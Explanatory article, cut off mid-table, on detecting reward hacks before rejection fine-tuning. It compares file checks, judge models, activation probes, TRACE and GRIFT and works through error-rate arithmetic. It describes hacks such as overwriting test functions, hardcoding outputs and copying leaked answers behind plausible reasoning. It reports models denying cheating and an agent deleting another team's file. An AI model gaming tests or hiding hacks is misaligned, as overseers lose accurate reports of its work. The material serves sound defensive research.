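# Filtering out detected reward hacks before fine-tuning a language model, and the risks of training on the detector's labels

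## Reward hacking, rejection fine-tuning and where a detector comes in

Reward hacking happens when a language model in training finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. NIST, the US standards institute, describes models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". The problem has grown as developers have come to train models on large numbers of tasks that a program can grade, such as code that must pass tests or maths problems with a known final answer, and people don't read most of the answers.

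One remedy for reward hacking is to filter the training data. The developer samples answers from the model, runs a detector over them, discards the ones it flags as hacks and fine-tunes the model on the rest. This sometimes works, but detectors make mistakes, and those mistakes affect which answers the model trains on.

### A coding task with tests the model can overwrite

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a small open-source environment for studying reward hacking. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Code that passed the unit tests earned 3.0 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. The tests ran through a function called `run_tests()`, but an answer could replace it with its own definition, and a version that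 checks nothing always passes. The model discovered this trick during training, without being prompted to cheat or shown examples of cheating.

The model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and training changes that distribution. The points are the *proxy reward*, the score that training uses. The *true reward* is what the designers care about, which is whether the program solves the problem. Wong and colleagues could come close to measuring it by testing the trained model with the trick disabled, but in ordinary training, establishing it for every sample usually takes too much work. The flaw that lets an answer replace its own tests is a *loophole*, and an answer that earns the proxy reward by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task is a *reward hack*.

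Overwriting the test function is only one way to hack the reward. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets up coding problems where an agent can also edit the test files or hardcode the outputs that the tests expect.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of a test suite's false positives. Ordinary false positives occur when incomplete tests miss a bug, whereas in a hack the model exploits something, such as a leaked solution. A hack can also produce correct code. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents across mixed tasks, describes a model working on a bug in the Django web framework. The model used the command `git show` to look up the real fix in the project's history, then changed the function. The resulting code may well have been correct, but the model had skipped the debugging.

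### Explicit and implicit hacks

An overwritten `run_tests()` is an explicit hack because anyone who reads the answer can see it. A hack that the model describes in its written reasoning is also explicit. With agents, the evidence may appear only in the command log. The Django fix would look unremarkable in the final code, but the log contains the `git show` command.

An implicit hack is one that the model's plausible-looking reasoning does not reveal. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such hacks by putting the correct answer to a maths problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID. On one problem, the model wrote plausible working that reached the leaked answer, 6, and never mentioned the ID. It answered 5 without the hint, so the written working was evidently not what had produced the 6.

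Closer reading does not reliably catch this, so Wang and colleagues labeled their data with a counterfactual test. They replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and ran the model again. If the model still solved the problem, they labeled its original answer honest. If it had succeeded with the correct leaked answer but failed with the wrong one, they labeled the original answer a hack.

Some implicit hacks need no leak. On multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test, which Wang and colleagues also studied, a model can guess the right letter and still write an argument for it, even one that does not support the choice. Asking the model whether it cheated is not reliable either. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated,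 and that most would not admit it when questioned.

### How common hacking is in late 2026

Cheating rates differ enormously among the newest models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm launched in early December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, a range of 16.6% to 44.1% for four open-weight models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The error bars are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), and Gray Swan counts more than attempts to trick a grader. For example, one agent told to free up space in a shared build cache deleted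 a file that another team was still using. Rates also depend heavily on circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents running on frontier models cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests is accepted. All of these are finished models, so a low rate here is weak evidence about a policy halfway through training, which is what a filter has to deal with.

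### From reward to training update

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make given example answers more likely. For a prompt *x* and an example answer *y* made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

L(*y* | *x*) = −Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

which means raising the probability of each token given the ones before it. The loss contains no term for quality. Whatever is in the training set, the model becomes more likely to write.

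In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines whether the update makes the answer more or less likely, and how strongly. Wong and colleagues used 16 prompts per step with 16 answers each, plus a KL term that discourages the model from drifting far from a reference model. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a prompt pass with a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. Each passing answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, whether it solved the problem or overwrote the tests, and each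 failing answer has an advantage of about −0.6.

Rejection fine-tuning sits between the two. It uses the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does, but it trains on them with the plain supervised loss:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each answer and keep the answers that earn it.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the kept answers by supervised fine-tuning.
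4. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy, for as many rounds as seem useful.

Answers that fail step 2 simply vanish. Nothing pushes their probability down directly; they lose ground only because the kept answers gain it.

Wang and colleagues credit the procedure to *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), short for "reward ranked fine-tuning". In RAFT the reward came from a second model that had learned to predict human preferences. The method sampled K answers for each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned on the kept answers and repeated until the reward stopped rising. It was attractive mainly because it was more practical than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose at the time. PPO typically needed four models in memory at once and was hard to tune, whereas RAFT could generate its data first and train afterwards, with one model loaded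 at a time.

Dong and colleagues also saw rejection fine-tuning as useful against reward hacking, because a developer can inspect the filtered set before training the model on it. A detector automates this inspection.

### Why the reward check lets hacks through

Step 2 selects answers by proxy reward alone. A successful hack earns that reward, so it goes into the training set, and step 3 trains the policy to write more answers like it.

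The filter does remove unsuccessful hacks, so it selects for hacks that work. *The Verification Horizon* reports figures from training runs of a Qwen-Turbo model in an environment that the team had already hardened. The model tampered with the evaluation harness in 8.25% of its attempts, and only 41% of those attempts passed, against 60% of attempts overall. It retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72% of those passed. These are correlations, and some of the attempts might have passed without the hack. Still, tampering would make up a smaller share of a training set of passes than of all attempts, and retrieval would make up a larger share.

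Suppose that in one round a policy writes 100 answers, of which 20 solve the task, 10 overwrite the tests and 70 fail. The filter keeps the 20 solutions and the 10 hacks. A policy that copied this set perfectly would hack a third of the time, up from a tenth, and solve the task two thirds of the time, up from a fifth. Plain rejection fine-tuning can therefore make a model better at the task and more prone to hacking in the same step. The problem is worst on hard tasks, where the policy almost never finds an honest solution and nearly everything the filter keeps is a hack.

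RAFT's original rule of keeping the best of K answers does not exclude reward hacks. Dong and colleagues describe the ideal result as a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer to each prompt. In the coding environment, an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5 points, while an answer that overwrites the tests also earns the 3.0 points for passing. The hack is therefore the highest-reward answer when the model cannot solve the problem.

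*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 frontier models on cybersecurity challenges. Under baseline conditions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. If a model were fine-tuned on those passes with the reward check as the only filter, more than a third of its training examples would be hacks.

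Wang and colleagues ran plain rejection fine-tuning as a control. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on prompts with leaked answers, stopped before hacking took over, sampled answers, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on a random subset. On code, true accuracy (the share of test problems the model solves honestly, as measured by the counterfactual test) fell from 19.6% to 15.9%, while accuracy on prompts that still contained the leak rose from 49.5% to 54.6%. On maths, true accuracy rose from 30.5% to 32.0% and accuracy with the leak rose from 42.0% to 45.8%, so the procedure does not always do net harm. The maths result fits the made-up numbers above, where removing failures raises the shares of both honest solutions and hacks. The code result is worse than those numbers predict. One plausible explanation is that the harder coding problems contributed mostly hacks,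 and the model learned to hack problems it could have solved honestly.

Reward hacking learned in fine-tuning may also spread to more harmful hacks. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on fairly harmless hacks led to hacking on other tasks, where the hack required serious harm and evading oversight. The post adds that the models' awareness of being evaluated may partly explain this.

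### The detector as a second check

A detector goes between steps 2 and 3. After the reward check has removed the failures, the detector labels each remaining answer as a hack or not, and the developer fine-tunes only on answers that earned the reward and drew no flag. The detector can be a second language model that reads the answer, a probe on the policy's internal activations, or a script that checks whether the test files have changed. (Developers can also use a detector inside reinforcement learning, to drop flagged answers from the update or to penalise them.)

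None of these is infallible. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, cautions that human inspection and language-model judges, the usual means of detection, can both be unreliable. Two rates describe a detector's mistakes. Take 200 invented answers that have all passed the tests, 80 of them hacks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Honest answer | 6 | 114 | 120 |

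*Recall* is the share of real hacks that the detector flags, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. The remaining 25% is the miss rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest answers that the detector wrongly flags, here 6 out of 120, or 5%. The 20 missed hacks go into the training set as examples to imitate. The 6 false alarms remove honest answers from the set, which matters most on hard problems that had few to begin with.

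"False positive" means different things for the test suite and the detector. For the test suite, it is a bad answer that passes, which includes every hack that fakes a solution. For the detector, it is an answer wrongly flagged as a hack.

Both rates also depend on which answers go into the table. In rejection fine-tuning, the detector runs only on answers that have already earned the reward, so its rates should be measured on those answers. A detector can score well across all samples by catching nearly every clumsy, failed attempt at tampering, yet still miss many of the hacks that succeed.

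## Choosing a detector and measuring its errors

A detector can catch a hack only if the hack shows up in what the detector examines. Overwriting a test function changes the code, so a short script can find it. Copying a leaked maths answer changes no files and may leave the written reasoning looking fine, so the remaining evidence is in how the model arrived at its answer. That evidence is harder to get, so it makes sense to start with the easier checks and see which hacks they miss.

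### File checks and hidden tests

The simplest detector compares the test files before and after the agent's work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues flag any edit to or deletion of the test script or test cases. This check takes almost no computation, but it raises false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script in six runs, and all six of its solutions were correct. It probably deleted the script because its training had taught it to clean up its own test files. In another run, Gemini modified the script but still submitted a program that passed the original version.

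File checks also miss hacks inside the solution itself, such as an agent writing the expected outputs into its program without touching a test. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested detectors on coding attempts by the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. They report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compare only answers to the same problem, so a detector can't do well merely by recognising problems that are easy to cheat on. A classifier using 15 features of the code's structure reached an AUC of 0.988 when the agent could edit the tests and 0.500 when it couldn't. Adding features that check the code for the example inputs and outputs raised the second figure to 0.973 and took 1.2 milliseconds per answer. These figures may be slightly too high, because the judge model that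 supplied the labels was also given the structural features.

Hidden tests can also catch hardcoding. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged programs that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Some honest programs also failed because they were slow or missed an edge case, but none failed more than one hidden test. Three programs by Claude Code passed every test with a heuristic that happened to work on the available inputs but would fail in general. Gabor and colleagues consider such heuristics undesirable but don't count them as reward hacks. A developer has to decide whether to count them before measuring a detector's errors, because recall depends on what counts as a hack. Hidden tests also don't help with the Django agent described earlier, since a fix copied from the project's history should pass them.

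### Judge models

Wong and colleagues tell their judge model how the grader works without naming the loophole, list some general ways of manipulating an evaluation, and ask for a score from 0 to 10. They also warn the judge not to trust comments and explanations in the answer.

Judges do well on clear-cut hacks. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 missed no hacks on problems with sound tests and raised one false alarm, on an honest program with an adjustable parameter. But the dataset contained only 12 hacks, and a judge that misses 22% of hacks would still catch all 12 about one time in twenty. People also reviewed only 27 solutions closely, nearly all of them because a detector had flagged them, so a hack that fooled every detector would probably have counted as honest.

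In a larger comparison, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave six off-the-shelf models the same prompt and 5,021 responses from six public datasets. At the same threshold, the false-positive rate varied widely by judge, from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. The gap is partly because GPT-5 Nano tends to give everything a high suspicion score, which a higher threshold would correct, but its AUC was also much lower (0.817 against 0.960).

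The four strongest judges with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of multi-turn tool-use transcripts than on the other sources, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. Those collections differ from the rest in several ways, so length may not be the cause, but the lower figures are the relevant ones for someone filtering agent runs. Removing the thinking from the input raised the AUC of one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849 and lowered that of Qwen Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. A developer should therefore test the exact combination of judge, prompt and input format that will do the filtering.

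Judges do worst on implicit hacks. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number. The models learned to reason normally and put a minus sign in front of the final answer, and a judge with 72 billion parameters often missed the hack. The judge did better when the loophole took some work to exploit. For example, if the prompt leaked the answer as "3×3+3" instead of "12", the model had to write out the sum, which the judge could detect. Larger judges generally detected more hacks, but hacks by stronger policies were harder to detect because the reasoning was more convincing.

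### Activation probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the policy's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. The policy already computes these when it writes the answer, so a probe can require very little extra computation. Jiang and colleagues take the activations of two layers at each generated token, compute a score for each token with a linear function, and average the eight highest scores. This adds 3.2 milliseconds and no extra tokens, and its AUC is 0.987. Adding the scores of two other activation probes and the file-based classifier raises the AUC to 0.997, at about 8 milliseconds. At a 1% false-positive rate, the combination catches 99% of hacks.

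Those figures come from hacks that the researchers elicited with prompts permitting cheating, because under a neutral prompt only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts contained a shortcut. They had also trained the probe on the same kinds of hack in the same environment. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, AUC on tampering was only 0.76 to 0.82. On a separate coding benchmark with planted loopholes, AUC fell to 0.634 for the probe that averages the top eight tokens, while a version that had scored slightly lower in the original environment reached 0.917. Choosing the probe with the best score on familiar data would therefore have selected the one that transferred badly.

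A probe needs labeled examples, and the labels determine what it learns. Jiang and colleagues compared labels for any attempted hack with labels for successful hacks only. Detectors trained on successes did badly at finding attempts in the editable-test setting, with AUCs from 0.133 to 0.650. An AUC far below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate attempted hacks as less suspicious than honest work, which makes sense if its training data labeled every failed attempt as harmless. Training on attempts raised the range to 0.962–0.998.

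When successes are scarce, labeling all attempts gives a probe far more training data than labeling only successes, even though rejection fine-tuning removes failed attempts before the detector runs. The test data for the editable-test setting had 2,478 attempts on 155 problems but only 333 successes on 20 problems, and 80% of those successes were on just three problems. A probe trained on all attempts still works on answers that pass. Among passing answers in the read-only setting, Jiang and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.993.

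A detector can also be trained on labels that identify which model wrote each answer, rather than whether the answer is a hack. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features, and applied linear classifiers to those features to estimate hacking token by token. The signal often appeared early in the reasoning and persisted. Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels recorded whether a hacking model or a control model had written the text. A filter instead has to separate good and bad answers from the same policy.

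### Labels for hacks that nobody can see

To measure a detector's recall, a developer needs to know which answers really are hacks. For implicit hacks, both *Gradient Fingerprints* and Wang, Joshi and colleagues use the counterfactual test described earlier, which reruns the model with a wrong hint. A wrong hint is a stricter test than no hint because it misleads a model that copies. If the loophole is in the grader, as with the negative numbers, regrading the same answer with a corrected grader is enough.

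The test also makes mistakes when it involves a rerun. If the policy can solve a problem honestly 60% of the time, a single rerun will fail 40% of the time, so the test will label about 40% of honest answers to that problem as hacks. It can also label a copied answer as honest if the rerun happens to solve the problem honestly. Several reruns per prompt would reduce both errors.

The counterfactual test also requires the developer to know the loophole, and a developer who knows that the prompts leak answers can remove the leak. So the test is most useful in experiments with planted loopholes, where it shows how well a detector would do on loopholes nobody has found.

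### TRACE: cutting the reasoning short

TRACE, the method that Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose, relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. A model that copies a leaked answer knows it from the start, however long it goes on reasoning. The method runs as follows:

1. Cut the written reasoning at several points, for example after 25%, 50% and 75%.
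2. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and force the model to answer.
3. Compute the average proxy reward at each cut. For maths, Wang, Joshi and colleagues sample five answers and take the share that earn the reward. For code, they sample one and take the share of tests it passes.
4. Plot the reward against the fraction of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve as the score.

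Suppose an honest answer earns average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under the curve of reward against fraction of reasoning is about 0.28. For a hack that earns 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later point, the area is about 0.98.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues set the threshold at the policy's average score before reinforcement learning, when they assume it isn't hacking yet. In one test on maths with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, against about 0.7 for the 72-billion-parameter judge. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are right.) On code, the scores were 0.6 and below 0.1. TRACE also caught the minus-sign trick, because a model forced to answer early already gave negative numbers.

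TRACE needs many extra answers per sample, one or more at every point where it cuts the reasoning. It can't work without reasoning to cut. One small model learned to skip its reasoning when it hacked, which left TRACE with nothing to measure, and the same would be true of the policy in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, which writes no reasoning. Multiple-choice questions also cause problems because a model can guess early, as does overthinking, where a model keeps reasoning long after it has found the answer without hacking. If the starting policy already hacks some prompts, its average score is too high, and the threshold based on it lets later hacks through.

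### GRIFT: clustering gradients

Wang and colleagues built GRIFT, short for "gradient fingerprint", to detect implicit hacks. It computes how the policy's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely, and groups answers that require similar changes. The hope is that copying a hint and working out a solution involve different computations, and so produce different gradients even when the text looks alike. For each prompt *x* and answer *y*, the method uses the supervised loss L(*y* | *x*) given earlier.

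**Choose the layers.** For each layer ℓ, compute the cosine similarity between its activations and those of the layer before, averaged over the answer's tokens and over all samples:

s_ℓ = mean of cos(h_(ℓ−1), h_ℓ).

The layers to keep are the five with the lowest similarity, where the representation changes most. On AR-LSAT, the law school logic questions, using only these layers raised F1 at an early checkpoint to 83%, from 73% with every layer.

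**Compute the gradient.** Attach LoRA adapters, small sets of extra trainable weights φ, to the chosen layers and leave the original weights frozen. Then calculate

g(*x*, *y*) = ∇_φ L(*y* | *x*; φ).

This is only a measurement, and the policy does not learn from it.

**Compress it.** Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix M with 1,024 rows and scale the result to length 1:

F(*x*, *y*) = Norm(M g(*x*, *y*) / √1024).

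A random projection roughly preserves the distances between vectors. After the scaling, only the gradient's direction matters, not its size.

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, splits all the fingerprints into two groups by assigning each one to the nearest of two centres (centroids). An expert model then labels the 16 answers closest to each centroid. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.3 for this step. The cluster with the larger share of honest labels becomes the honest cluster, with centroid μ⁺, and the other becomes the hacking cluster, with centroid μ⁻.

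**Score each answer.** Calculate the squared distances D⁺ = ‖F − μ⁺‖² and D⁻ = ‖F − μ⁻‖², then

S = exp(−D⁻) / (exp(−D⁺) + exp(−D⁻)).

Under this formula, a high score means a probable hack, although Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that honest answers score higher. For example, if D⁺ is 0.4 and D⁻ is 1.0, the answer is closer to the honest centroid, and S is about 0.35. A filter that uses the formula should therefore keep low-scoring answers. A developer who followed the introduction would keep the high-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on the hacks.

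#### How well it works

Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with TRACE and with judges from the Qwen2.5 family at several points during training. The approximate F1 scores were:

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Judge | Source of the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 80% | 60% | 40% | GPT-5 |
| Code | 80% | 60% | 10% | Counterfactual test |
| BigMath, early steps | 76–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% | Counterfactual test |

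The AR-LSAT figures measure something slightly different from the others because those questions contain no leaked answer to swap. GPT-5 instead decided whether the reasoning supported the chosen answer. GRIFT also had some advantage in the comparison, since a stronger model labeled 32 answers for it while the judges got no labels.

Gradients seem to contain useful information that activations lack. On BigMath, a collection of maths problems, clustering the activations of the same layers gave an F1 of 0.65 at step 5, compared with 0.77 for GRIFT. A linear classifier on those activations scored only 0.49, whereas the probes that Jiang and colleagues trained on explicit coding hacks were nearly perfect.

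GRIFT is slow, however. Wang and colleagues report that it takes an average of 2.8 minutes per sample with layer selection and 10.2 minutes without it. Even 2.8 minutes seems very long for computing one gradient of a 4-billion-parameter model, so anyone planning to filter thousands of answers should time it first.

#### Why it fails when hacks dominate

On BigMath, GRIFT's F1 was 0.77 at step 5, 0.76 at step 10, 0.67 at step 15 and 0.16 at step 20, by which point 92% of the answers were hacks. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to this imbalance, because K-means tends to produce groups of similar size.

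The arithmetic shows why. K-means looks for the split that maximises

(n₁ n₂ / n) × (distance between the two centroids)²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and n is the total. With 500 hacks and 500 honest answers, separating the two kinds gives a weight of 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 250. With 920 hacks and 80 honest answers, the weight drops to 73.6. Cutting the whole set roughly in half still has a weight of 250, so K-means will prefer that cut if its centroids are a little over half as far apart as the centroids of hacks and honest answers. The hacks may differ from each other in topic or style by that much. The algorithm then returns two clusters made up mostly of hacks, and the expert still has to call one of them honest.

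Splitting the fingerprints into two groups can also fail without a large imbalance. At step 25 on AR-LSAT, the fingerprints formed three groups, and F1 had fallen from 83% to 77%. GRIFT therefore suits a checkpoint where hacking has started but not become dominant. Wang and colleagues used it at such a checkpoint to filter data for fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues report F1 scores without specifying whether hacks or honest answers are the positive class, and the choice makes a large difference when 92% of answers are hacks. Flagging a random half of the answers would give an F1 of about 0.65 for finding hacks and about 0.14 for finding honest answers. A score of 0.16 is therefore either roughly chance at finding honest answers or far worse than chance at finding hacks. Readers can't recover recall and the false-positive rate from such a score, and those are the figures needed to judge a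 filter.

#### What the expert model missed

In the code experiments, the expert model spot-checked answers from the honest cluster at five checkpoints and judged 94% to 100% of them to be honest. According to the counterfactual test, only 55% to 59% of the cluster was honest. A developer who relied on the spot check would have expected a nearly clean training set, but more than 40% of its answers would have been hacks.

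Some of the gap may arise because the expert saw only the answers nearest the centroid, while the counterfactual test covered the whole cluster. But Wang and colleagues also conclude that the expert overestimates honesty. GRIFT can still work, because it needs the expert only to identify which cluster is more honest. The counterfactual test found just 9% to 10% honest answers in the hacking cluster, so the expert had labeled the clusters correctly. However, the expert's percentages are not a reliable estimate of how many hacks remain.

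Filtering out the hacking cluster would also discard some honest answers. On BigMath at steps 5 and 10, about a third of the answers in that cluster were honest, compared with about 80% in the honest cluster.

### Setting the threshold

Most of these detectors produce a score, and the developer decides how high it must be to count as a flag. A lower threshold catches more hacks and flags more honest answers. Wong and colleagues give the figures for a probe that had trained on general examples of deception and had never seen the coding task, along with those for four judges:

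| Detector on coding answers | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% |
| Deception probe, middle threshold | 51% | 9.6% |
| Deception probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% |
| Judge: Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% |
| Judge: GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% |
| Judge: Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% |
| Judge: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% |

The three probe rows come from the same probe, which has an AUC of 0.84. No threshold makes it a good filter, because it either misses most hacks or discards a large share of the honest work. Kimi K2.5 matches the probe's best recall with about an eighth of the false alarms. A probe that Wong and colleagues trained on the coding task itself did much better, with an AUC of 0.983 and 92% recall, but they needed labeled answers from three training runs that had already ended in hacking.

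Wong and colleagues set the detector's thresholds to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the deception data, but on coding answers the rates were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%. The strictest threshold carried over well, but the loosest gave about four times the intended rate, so a threshold set on one dataset can't be trusted on another.

Judges return whole-number scores and tend to use only a few of them, so the developer can't set the false-positive rate to an arbitrary value. Wong and colleagues aimed for 5% on the coding answers, but the strictest usable setting for DeepSeek V4 Flash still flagged 11.1% of honest ones. A judge that works well on one task may also do poorly on another. In a medical chat environment, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, Qwen3 235B caught only 14% of hacks at a 3.2% false-positive rate.

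A practical way to set the detector's threshold is to use a labeled sample of the policy's own answers that earned the reward. Estimating a false-positive rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 460 honest answers, and estimating a recall of about 90% to within five points takes roughly 140 hacks. If a tenth of the rewarded answers are hacks, finding 140 means labeling about 1,400.

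The labels also contain errors. Jiang and colleagues first had a judge label only the attempts that passed or changed the visible tests, and treated the rest as honest. When they checked the rest, they found 8,413 more hacks, mostly emptied test files and failed attempts at hardcoding. A later human audit, with help from a language model, agreed with the final labels on 97% of 305 attempts. The 3% disagreement is larger than the 1% false-positive rate they report for their best detector, so an apparent false alarm could easily be a labeling error. All of these figures describe a detector before anyone trains a policy against it, and Wong and colleagues found that such figures poorly predict how a detector performs during training.

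## Calculating what is left after the filter

The policy trains on the rewarded answers that remain after filtering. The makeup of this training set depends on the detector's recall and false-positive rate, how many of the rewarded answers were hacks before filtering, and how often the policy succeeds when it attempts the task honestly. With these four numbers, a developer can estimate before training whether a round of rejection fine-tuning will make hacking rarer or more common.

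### The filtered distribution

Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the policy gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Let v(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the answer earns the proxy reward and 0 if it doesn't, and let d(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise. The filter keeps the answers with v = 1 and d = 0, so the kept answers to prompt *x* follow the distribution

q(*y* | *x*) = π(*y* | *x*) · v(*x*, *y*) · (1 − d(*x*, *y*)) / Z(*x*),

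where Z(*x*) is the probability that an answer passes both checks. Dividing by Z(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If 20% of the answers to a prompt pass, each of them is five times as likely under q as it was under the policy.

The surviving answers keep their relative probabilities. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of distribution for a checker that accepts or rejects each answer. It is the closest distribution to the original policy that contains only accepted answers, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence is −log Z(*x*), so a stricter filter requires a bigger change. The paper also shows that supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples from a fixed starting model fits the new policy to q. Its checker is a proof assistant, which makes very few mistakes.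 With a less reliable detector, q includes the missed hacks, and fine-tuning fits the policy to those as well.

### The residual hack rate

Suppose that a share *h* of the rewarded answers are hacks, and that the detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. It misses *h*(1 − *r*) of the answers as hacks and correctly passes (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) of them as honest. The residual hack rate, the share of hacks among the answers left after filtering, is therefore

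*h*(1 − *r*) / [*h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose 40% of 10,000 rewarded answers are hacks. Filtering them with a detector that has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate leaves 800 of the 4,000 hacks and 5,400 of the 6,000 honest answers. The resulting training set has 6,200 answers, and 12.9% of them are hacks.

Recall affects the residual hack rate much more than the false-positive rate does. Raising recall from 80% to 90% would cut the residual rate to 6.9%, while eliminating every false alarm would only cut it to 11.8%. The main harm from the false alarms is the loss of 600 honest answers.

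The same detector also does much worse when hacking is already common:

| Hacks among rewarded answers | Hacks left after the filter |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 12.9% |
| 70% | 34.1% |
| 90% | 66.7% |

Wang and colleagues found that 88% of the BigMath answers that GRIFT selected for fine-tuning passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. This suggests that about 12% of GRIFT's training set and 29% of TRACE's were hacks, though the counterfactual test itself makes errors.

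Is 12% a lot? One theoretical result makes it sound harmless. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a simple classifier that trains on machine-generated labels, a share *p* of which are wrong. A filter keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the trained classifier is always right if *p* is below

*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

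and always wrong if *p* is above it. This breakdown point is where wrong labels make up half of the kept data. For the detector in the example, φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.2, so *p*\* is 82%, and a starting share of 40% would be perfectly safe.

That conclusion doesn't apply to a language model that samples its answers. The classifier gives one label for each input, so it can be right whenever most of the training labels for that kind of input are correct. A policy trained on a set with 12.9% hacks can hack about 12.9% of the time. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama-2, selection by the stronger Llama-3 gave worse results than selection by Llama-2 itself. This suggests that a stronger model may not be a better detector.

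### Whether one round makes hacking more or less common

The residual hack rate describes the training set. To see whether hacking is growing, compare the policy's attempts before and after training. Suppose that hacks always earn the reward and that honest attempts succeed at rate *s*. Out of every 100 hacks, 100(1 − *r*) reach the training set. Out of every 100 honest attempts, 100*s* earn the reward and 100*s*(1 − *f*) reach the training set. If the trained policy hacks and attempts the task honestly in the same proportions as its training set, one round multiplies the odds of hacking against honest attempts by

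(1 − *r*) / (*s*(1 − *f*)).

Hacking becomes rarer only if this factor is below 1, which requires

*r* > 1 − *s*(1 − *f*).

With no detector, the factor is 1/*s*, so hacking's share grows unless every honest attempt succeeds. The reward check discards failed honest attempts, and a detector has to offset that loss by removing hacks. Wong and colleagues report that their policy solved about 35% of problems honestly around the time hacking broke out. With that solve rate and 5% false positives, recall must exceed about 67% to shrink hacking's share. If honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, recall must exceed about 95%.

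The table applies the formula to the detector settings that Wong and colleagues measured on coding answers, as given in the previous section. It also shows the factor for a solve rate of 20%, which is what the policy managed before training:

| Detector | Recall | False positives | Factor at 35% solve rate | Factor at 20% solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe, strict | 13% | 0.8% | 2.51 | 4.39 |
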